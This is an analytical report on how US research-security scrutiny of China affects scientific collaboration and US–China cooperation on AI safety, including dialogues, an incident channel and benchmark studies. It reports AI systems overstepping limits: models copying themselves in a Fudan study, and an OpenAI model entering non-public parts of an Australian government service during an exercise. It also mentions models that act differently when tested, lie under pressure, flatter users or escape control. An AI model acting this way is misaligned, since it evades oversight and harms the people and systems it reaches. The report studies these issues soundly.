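Supporters of the scrutiny can point to three kinds of benefit: prevented thefts, ties that researchers disclosed, and technology kept from the Chinese armed forces. Only disclosure has much data behind it. NIH found undisclosed foreign affiliations in most of its cases. Xie and colleagues also cite a sharp fall by 2021 in the number of researchers with posts in both countries. Officials worried most about those posts, so the campaign probably changed the behaviour it was meant to change. But many dual posts were lawful and openly declared, and the figures do not show how many of the abandoned ones were unlawful or undisclosed.

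Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* family of journals, wrote in an opinion piece, *The China Initiative must end*, that the programme had turned up little if any evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. His description fits the university cases fairly well but overlooks the corporate convictions. None of the four research teams tried to measure whether a Chinese weapons programme had gone without something it needed. A defence official may welcome Aghion's finding that Chinese materials scientists published less, but those papers were open to everyone, and a weapons laboratory does not need to publish.

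Deterrence is hard to observe because a person who decides against stealing a file leaves no record. More convictions can mean more theft or better detection. A cancelled project with a Chinese university looks the same in a database whether it would have passed secrets to the army or produced a treatment for liver disease. The same fear deters theft and discourages legitimate research, so a fall in joint papers could reflect either or both.

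NIH's current figures can't show whether its disclosure rules work, because they cover only scientists already under suspicion. If NIH audited a random sample of grants every year, a falling rate of undisclosed positions would be good evidence that the rules work.

Monica Bertagnolli, then the director of NIH, acknowledged that government action against China had "unintended consequences" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research.

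### More openness or more restriction?

The dispute over openness continues among specialists. In November 2026 the Washington think tank Brookings published an exchange between experts who differ over it, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*

Supporters of openness can argue that the United States is damaging its own main advantage. The Quincy Institute says that openness is built into the American research system, so restrictions are likely to weaken that system more than they weaken China. American scientists warned that the White House's August 2026 move to restrict federally funded work with China would hurt US competitiveness, according to Xinhua's *Scientists say U.S. will suffer if White House bars research with China* (2026), which cites The Washington Post.

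The evidence supports this argument much better for the loss of researchers than for the loss of collaboration. Flynn and colleagues found fewer Chinese doctoral students in the United States and lower productivity among ethnically Chinese researchers there, with no matching loss in China. The damage to collaboration per researcher was similar on both sides, and Aghion and colleagues think China lost more overall. In 2018, about 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, while 99,000 in the United States were working with Chinese colleagues. There is less support for the worry that Americans will lose track of Chinese science, since they still cite Chinese papers as often as before. They may have lost early knowledge of unpublished work, but none of these studies measures that.

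Supporters of restriction accept that joint research benefits both countries, but argue that the United States should care about its lead over a military rival. On that view, a policy that harms American science can be worthwhile if it harms China more. Aghion's results partly support this view, because the losses fell mainly on China's best researchers and were larger in fields that Americans dominate. ASPI interprets the fall in joint critical-technology research as a sign that protective policies are having an effect.

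The scrutiny was meant to slow the transfer of sensitive technology, and reducing joint papers was only a means of doing so. China's output of leading research continued to grow. The losses that Jia and colleagues measured were also in the life sciences, far from most weapons work, and the fields with the largest losses grew more slowly in both countries. A policy that gave the United States a military advantage would ideally cause heavy losses in a few sensitive fields and almost none elsewhere. Simon and Wagner's table shows some movement toward that pattern, though it also includes bus routes and water treatment.

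Both sides could accept narrower rules in principle. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes that scientific societies, security officers and government agree on how to sort joint research by risk, with a top category for work too dangerous to share. This would give researchers firmer guidance than a vague federal warning. But it would depend on reviewers who can judge a project separately from its partner, and in the experiment by Furnas and colleagues, environmental science with China suffered a penalty, as did robotics.

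## What scrutiny does to US–China work on AI safety

Americans and Chinese work together on AI safety through joint papers, expert meetings and, since 2024, occasional talks between their governments. American restrictions affect these to very different degrees. Researchers may lose grants and cannot freely share unpublished material, but expert meetings continue and staff from blacklisted organisations take part in them. The research-security rules do not apply to talks between officials.

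*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collaboration from coordination. In collaboration, two sides carry out a task together, as when two laboratories test a model. In coordination, they state a common view and act on it separately, as when governments sign a declaration on safe AI. Scrutiny falls mostly on collaboration, because people who work together exchange code, data and experience, whereas a public declaration passes on nothing useful to a spy.

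### Joint papers

Bucknall and colleagues counted the foreign co-authors on AI safety papers by American researchers. China overtook Britain as the largest source of these co-authors in 2017 and has remained the largest since. But a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

China therefore remained the main foreign partner throughout the China Initiative, which is good evidence that the prosecutions did not end joint safety research. The research may still have suffered, because China could have stayed first even if the number of joint papers fell, as long as papers with Britain did not outnumber them. The count also leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it predates the blacklisting of Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the National Science Foundation's plan to bar work with listed institutions.

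Nobody appears to have estimated how many joint safety papers the scrutiny prevented. The Quincy Institute found that joint papers on neural network applications fell by 54% over a decade, which gives some reason to expect a loss in safety research. But AI safety was a tiny field ten years ago and has grown quickly, so joint work in it may also have grown, though less than it would have without the scrutiny.

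An American professor and a colleague at Tsinghua University still do not need an export licence to write an open paper on detecting deception in AI models. Funding is the more immediate problem, because the proposed NSF rule would make many American safety researchers choose between a Chinese partner and an NSF grant. The rule is not yet final, so any effect so far comes from researchers acting early or from the reviews in which NSF already applies it.

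Safety research also depends more than most computer science on material that people have reason to keep private, such as unpublished tests and new ways around a model's safeguards. Export controls exempt only open results, so the findings that are legally easiest to share are those Chinese researchers could have read anyway.

Chinese researchers have less access to American models than Americans have to Chinese ones. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese safety researcher who wants to test them must work abroad or get around the ban. The law does not require this policy, but the companies adopted it partly for security reasons. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their weights, so Americans can test those models without the developers' help. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, published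 an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that it had run from downloaded weights.

The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 is the clearest case of an American control interrupting safety work, though it had little to do with joint projects. Anyone outside the company who was studying the model's behaviour lost access along with its other users, whatever their nationality.

Open publication continues despite the scrutiny, and some of it is important. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Western researchers had worried about this ability for years. They could read the Fudan paper and dispute what it proved without meeting the people who wrote it, but they could not easily learn which experiments had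 failed, as a co-author would have.

### Expert meetings

The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. They bring together some of the most senior computer scientists in the field, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for governments to prepare for AI emergencies and for developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

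BAAI helped to organise the Beijing meeting. A year later, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so sharing private material with it now requires a licence. At least one American has probably dropped a project with BAAI for this reason, but there is no public record of such a case.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It includes former officials and military officers as well as academics, and has worked on basic matters such as a shared glossary. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had attended two private meetings in Geneva the year before with Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. Governments on both sides knew about those meetings.

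Singapore hosts the broadest of these gatherings. Its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, in May 2026, was followed by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The table shows some of the American and Chinese organisations whose staff took part.

| | American | Chinese |
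|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| Universities and research institutes | Harvard, University of California, Berkeley | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang University, Shanghai AI Lab |
| Government bodies | None named | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

An employee of Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, contributed to the same document as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. This was possible because everyone was writing for publication. The contributors agreed that the most urgent research problems are developing tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, safeguards that survive when a user retrains a downloaded model, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. They also set out ten principles for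 managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires.

All this is coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, because the participants agreed on what to study and each laboratory then studied it separately. Bengio and colleagues argue that the participants could share much of what they learn while losing little or no competitive advantage. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which covers a large part of what the companies know.

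The Singapore report names people from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but apparently nobody from the American centre. The list doesn't show why. American officials may have avoided appearing in a document alongside Huawei and a Chinese state body, or they may have been busy or uninterested.

The location of the meetings also has more than one possible explanation. The four International Dialogues held between 2023 and 2025 all took place outside the United States, as did the Singapore exchanges. Meeting elsewhere spares Chinese participants an American visa application. But Singapore also wants to be known as neutral ground, and the first International Dialogue took place in England shortly before the British government's AI safety summit.

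Participants have published little about being refused visas, avoiding listed institutions or fearing that someone will report them. Their joint statements list what they agreed on but not who stayed away. The documented obstructions, such as the sanctions notice that NeurIPS sent in error in March 2026 and Beijing's instructions to leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, affected AI research in general. Safety researchers of Chinese origin probably share the worry about working with China that Xie and colleagues found in their survey, but nobody has surveyed them separately.

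The survival of the meetings is weak evidence of how scrutiny affects junior researchers. Those who attend are mostly prize-winning professors, institute directors and staff of companies with legal departments. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher in California has more to lose from a contact with Beijing, has no lawyer, and is usually not invited. If fear is keeping people out of joint safety work, most of them will be researchers like this, and their absence would not show in a list of famous signatories.

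Some participants certainly report back to their governments. Chinese officials have told some AI researchers to brief them after trips to the United States. Track-two dialogues exist partly so that governments hear what was said, though a counterintelligence officer may see this reporting as intelligence collection. An American who attends a dialogue should assume that both governments will get an account of it and should not share company secrets there.

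### Government talks, from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions and pressure. The two sides issued no joint statement. Six months later President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had planned further AI talks, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but held no second round before Biden left office.

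China complained about the export controls in Geneva, but it is only an inference that they contributed to that gap. Washington had told Beijing before the talks that its technology restrictions were not open to negotiation, and an American election also intervened.

The US and Chinese governments took up AI safety again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to new talks but announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Concern had risen in both capitals after Anthropic released a Mythos model in April with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks.

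Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York in September, the week of Xi's visit to Washington. Economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at these trade consultations, according to Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The plans included an emergency hotline and an effort to reach a common view on AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

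As the summit closed, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own list of results. The two versions of the AI item, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly the same. Both create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The United States promises the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promises it "in November 2026".

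The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This work is separate from the AI channel, though an AI incident that looked like an attack could quickly involve both.

Moving AI into the trade consultations was practical because trade officials already meet regularly and have their presidents' attention. It also gave responsibility for AI safety to people who work mainly on tariffs and market access, whereas the American delegation in Geneva had come from the White House national security staff and the State Department.

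### Did the November round take place?

Bessent set out US aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected to discuss this with the Chinese during that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to Phoenix (凤凰网), *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

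The Chinese agenda was somewhat different. In the commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been too short in September and that specifics would have to wait for November. The account expected the two sides to define "major risk", settle which incidents each must report and how fast, and bring more countries into the discussion. Both agendas included incident reports, but only the American one mentioned checks before release, which would show each side how the other tests its models.

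Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those were. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for safety cooperation.

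The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. But he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major" military actions. Air-defence systems can fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react, so the wider version would restrict equipment that armed forces already use, while the narrower one might restrict very little. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

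None of these accounts describes a separate meeting of officials under the new dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen summit had ended, an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still referred to the next dialogue as planned for November. There is no public confirmation that the November round took place as a separate event. American officials may regard the conversations in Shenzhen as that round, since Bessent had said he would raise the subject there. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or postponed the meeting.

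The known results are a promise of undefined guardrails and an oral understanding about military decisions. No text has been published for either. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At a Brookings panel in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two modest goals for November: a regular, structured dialogue and a working way to discuss incidents that cross borders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Neither was visibly in place by the end of November.

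### The incident channel

Bessent says each government should be able to warn the other quickly when one of its models causes a serious incident. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel, what would count as an incident or what the other side should do after a warning. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

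During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. An explanation from Washington would have sounded like an excuse unless the two governments had already agreed how to handle such cases.

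Counterintelligence concerns make it hard to decide what to include in a warning. To be believed, an American official might have to explain what the model did and how it got out, which could reveal a security weakness or an ability that Beijing did not know about. Saying too little would leave the other side guessing. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which the governments discuss a few incidents using public information before they negotiate what each must disclose. This would build some familiarity at low risk, but it would not help much with incidents that are not yet public, which are the ones for which a hotline is most useful.

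No export rule or visa ban is publicly known to have delayed the channel. Chan and others describe distrust as the obstacle, and it has many causes besides the scrutiny of scientists, including Taiwan, hacking and the chip controls.

### The dispute over whether to talk

Former American officials who dealt with China defend the talks on national security grounds. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Her argument carries weight because she used to help enforce the controls. Chinese companies publish a great deal about their models but little about what Chinese officials fear or how they would respond to an accident. A few hours with those officials can reveal which risks they take seriously, even if they stick to prepared statements.

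Chinese officials learn the same things about Washington, and may send people who know little. Chu added that a country that cuts itself off cannot understand its rival's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but a Chinese official who reads it will conclude that the Americans are using a safety dialogue to gather intelligence, which is what American sceptics suspect China of doing.

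Those sceptics have a reasonable case. Bucknall and colleagues set out the main risks for a country that is ahead. Safety work can help the rival catch up, and some of it involves secrets. An expert who explains how to test whether a model can help to design a biological weapon may have to explain something about such weapons. Employees of Chinese companies and state institutes cannot easily refuse to tell the security services what they heard. On this view, the United States has more to lose from an open conversation because it knows more.

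The strength of this objection depends heavily on who is talking and about what. Trade officials have no model weights to give away, and the Singapore participants wrote a public document. None of the known thefts from American AI companies involved a safety meeting, though careless talk seldom leaves evidence. The risk is much greater when engineers from leading companies discuss unpublished methods, but companies can forbid that while the dialogue continues. The American lead has also shrunk. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Such scores are a crude measure, but as the gap closes, Americans have less to give away and can learn more from the exchange.

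Another worry is that China will use the talks to weaken export controls. Chinese diplomats raised the controls in Geneva, and the AI dialogue is now part of a negotiation in which the two sides exchange economic concessions. Bessent, who speaks for the American side on AI, has also publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. An official who needs a successful summit might be tempted to offer chips in return for a statement on safety.

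So far, talking to China about AI safety has not stopped Washington from restricting chips. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi went ahead with the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This one episode doesn't rule out a later bargain over chips.

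Many Chinese participants instead conclude from that week that a country cannot sincerely ask for cooperation on safety while trying to hold back its partner's technology. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Paris in February 2025 that the worsening relationship was damaging joint efforts to manage AI's risks. The best evidence for this position is the treatment of BAAI. The institute helped bring Western scientists to Beijing to agree on red lines, and the United States blacklisted it a year later. Even if that decision was justified, a Chinese scientist considering whether to host another meeting would notice that BAAI's help had earned it no goodwill.

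The complaint about listed institutes is stronger than the one about chips. Limits on chips do not stop anyone from reporting an escaped AI agent, and two governments can want to avoid the same accident without trusting each other. Beijing has its own restrictions, including limits on its researchers' travel and controls on rare earths, and it still expects Washington to talk. Chinese behaviour also suggests that the US controls are not decisive. Huawei's employee was still contributing to joint work seven years after the company joined the Entity List, and Beijing agreed to both the dialogue and the incident channel while the controls were in force. Yuyuan Tantian itself judged this autumn, after talking to people in the field, including participants in track-two talks, that the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months.

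James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the talks can go far in either direction. He told the Brookings panel that arms control is the wrong model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require. He would start with standards and guidelines. Sheehan wants technical exchanges on how to build test environments that a model cannot escape and how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. These exchanges would be more useful than another statement of principles. But they would require engineers who know how the tests work, whose contacts with China attract the most scrutiny.

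## Can safety research be separated from capability research?

An American engineer who teaches a safety method to Chinese colleagues may also help them build a stronger model. The size of this side effect, called a capability externality, varies widely. Some safety work, most famously the training method behind ChatGPT, has made models far more useful, while other work adds nothing to what they can do.

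### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This gives it knowledge but doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
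2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answers many more requests, and the training software adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

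P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% with a one-point lead. In the third step, the software maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

Safety researchers developed RLHF because people can often recognise good behaviour but can't write it down as a formula, and a machine with a badly written goal may pursue it in ways nobody wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presented the method as a way to make language models act as their users intend. The team applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, and people preferred the new model's answers to the original's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with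 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The small model almost certainly contained no more knowledge than a model over 100 times its size, so RLHF must mostly have made existing knowledge easier to use. But customers pay for that usefulness, and a rival developer wants it just as much.

People disagree about how much RLHF sped up the industry. In a forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defended his early work on the method. He argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well, so RLHF made little difference to companies' income. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment. ChatGPT also had a better underlying model and a free, simple website, but a chatbot that ignored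 instructions would not have attracted so many users.

Defenders of safety research also argue that few people do it and that they aren't trying to speed anything up, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be small. Critics reply that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved little by working on it, and if companies wouldn't have, those researchers share responsibility for the acceleration. This argument overlooks the possibility that safety researchers brought the method forward by only a year or two, with modest harm and benefit.

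### Testing whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Developers report safety using benchmarks, standard tests that score each model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these tests measure anything other than general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. That sum is a model's capability score:

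capability score of model i = w₁B(i,1) + w₂B(i,2) + … + w₁₂B(i,12)

Here B(i,j) is model i's score on benchmark j, and w is the weight the method gives that benchmark. The resulting single score captured 71% of the variation among the chat models, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders. A correlation of 100% means the orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one reverses the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

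| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated tricks to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
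| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation above 80% with capability looks like one more capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, including MT-Bench, which measures roughly what RLHF trains a model to do. On the safety benchmarks with the lowest correlations, more capable models scored worse because they flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

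A better measure can sometimes separate safety from ability. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. A common measure of this, the Brier score, adds together two quantities:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the first scores better only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

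These correlations show whether capable models tend to be safer. A government would also want to know about capability externalities, which occur when safety work makes models more capable. Measuring them would require applying a safety method to one model and testing its abilities before and after. A low correlation is therefore only a hint that joint work on a problem would do little to improve a rival's capabilities. The WMDP result also shows that a subject can be distinct from general safety progress and still be one of the last that a government would want to discuss with a rival.

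### Criticism and later findings

Several of the researchers summarised the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), and readers raised objections. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the fact that both increased over the same period. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with heavy safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but called them a practical starting point. Another reader noted that even a strong correlation matters little if all the models score about the same.

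The post recommended measuring honesty separately from accuracy, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) did so. Its test pressures models to lie and separately checks their beliefs. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.873 on a scale from −1 to 1) but less honest (−0.599). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation between their safety and their general quality (about 0.10).

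*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations between test scores can be unreliable when few models are tested. The study ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. Across seven models, scores on two of the tests had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

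The correlation also depended on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, a test in which a model decides whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.76 under the official score, but 0.16 when Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model recognised safe behaviour. A program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the official score.

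The percentages in *Safetywashing* come from 26 models that are now old, so they aren't a sound basis for deciding what to share with China. The broader finding that some safety properties improve with capability and others don't has held up better. If a property improves as models become more capable, Chinese developers will get it without American help. Help could make a real difference on problems that persist in stronger models, such as lying under pressure.

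### Four risks in four kinds of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues approached the question by judging particular kinds of cooperation. They considered four ways in which joint safety work could hurt a country:

- It could advance the frontier, giving everyone more powerful and perhaps more dangerous AI.
- It could help the rival more, so that the leading country loses part of its lead.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how AI might attack a power grid, for example, someone has to describe the grid.
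- It could open a way to do harm, such as hiding a flaw in jointly written software.

They rated each risk in four areas of work that people had already proposed for cooperation.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
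| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. An inspector might confirm that a company used no more computing power than it declared. Such a check doesn't improve anyone's model, and the two sides can limit it to facts that both already know. Some mathematical methods of checking software could reveal properties that its developers had missed, but a joint project can leave those methods out. Exposing secrets is a bigger problem, because an inspector inside a data centre sees its equipment and security. Devices that work without knowledge of the chip's design would reduce that risk. A rival might also build into the verification tools a hidden way to fake compliance, so Bucknall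 and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written rules and good practice, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They score best because negotiators mostly write down what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries, and Chinese companies have sometimes gained from this at foreign competitors' expense.

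Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software for safety experiments, is harder to separate from capability research because its uses are so broad. A cluster of chips bought to study deception can train almost any model. Building on existing national systems may reveal how they work, and a partner could misuse the equipment or tamper with it. One advantage of sharing is that each side can see some of what the other is doing on the same machines. Simple software for running tests carries much less risk than a shared cluster.

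Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A test doesn't improve a model by itself, but testers try to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can be valuable. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Tests for weapons or hacking skills also require expert knowledge that a government may want to keep secret, and joint testing may give a rival access to the model itself. Tests for false or biased statements avoid most of these problems.

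Verification and protocols are rated least risky because they deal with claims and existing knowledge, while infrastructure and evaluations give a partner tools. The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers and cover risks, not benefits. A protocol everyone already agrees on may be harmless because it changes very little. The table also omits training methods. RLHF, which Bucknall and colleagues use as their example of a capability externality, would probably have been rated as risky before it became public.

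### What the Singapore participants would share

The scientists and company staff who took part in the May 2026 exchange in Singapore made their own list of subjects on which rivals gain by working together. They compared such work to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for sales. The list includes:

- thresholds for deciding when a risk is unacceptable
- reports of AI incidents
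- filters that remove child abuse images and instructions for biological weapons from training data
- chip-based devices that prove a company is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets
- standards for identifying AI agents online
- ways to manage the risks of models that anyone can download.

Most of this fits the ratings above, since the thresholds, reports and standards count as protocols and the chip-based devices count as verification. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because at least four people, including Ben Bucknall and Yoshua Bengio, contributed to both documents, and the later one cites the earlier.

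The Singapore participants called better tests for dangerous capabilities a shared global interest and said that progress might be critical within months, while Bucknall and colleagues stressed the secrets that such tests can reveal. Both may be right, which would make testing the hardest area to handle. Filters for a model's training data also need some care, since a precise description of what to remove could lead someone else to that material.

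The Singapore participants were more cautious about scalable oversight, a popular line of safety research that looks for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to supervise stronger ones. They warned that it could also help developers push capabilities beyond what people can monitor. Ren and colleagues had a similar complaint, because the benchmarks used in this research, including QuALITY, turned out to test capabilities.

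### An illustrative calculation

A leading country that shares a safety method reduces the chance of an accident abroad that also harms its own people. It may also help its rival catch up. Sharing pays if

fall in accident risk × loss from an accident > months the rival gains × value of one month's lead

The numbers below are invented, and only show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose one month of lead is worth 1 unit to the leader, and a serious accident in the rival's country would do the leader 200 units of harm. Without sharing, the chance of such an accident over five years is 3%. Sharing the method cuts it to 2% but lets the rival gain half a month on the leader.

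| Assumption | Benefit to the leader | Cost to the leader | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| The rival gains three months instead of half a month | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| A month's lead is worth 5 units instead of 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| The rival uses its safer systems 50% more | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the starting case, the leader should share the method. The answer changes if the method gives the rival more than two months, or if a month's lead is worth more than 4 units. Researchers could estimate how many months a method would give the rival, but the value of a month's lead is largely a political judgement that evidence about AI won't settle. Someone who cares only about their own country's safety and prosperity may set it close to zero, while someone who expects a war over Taiwan will set it very high.

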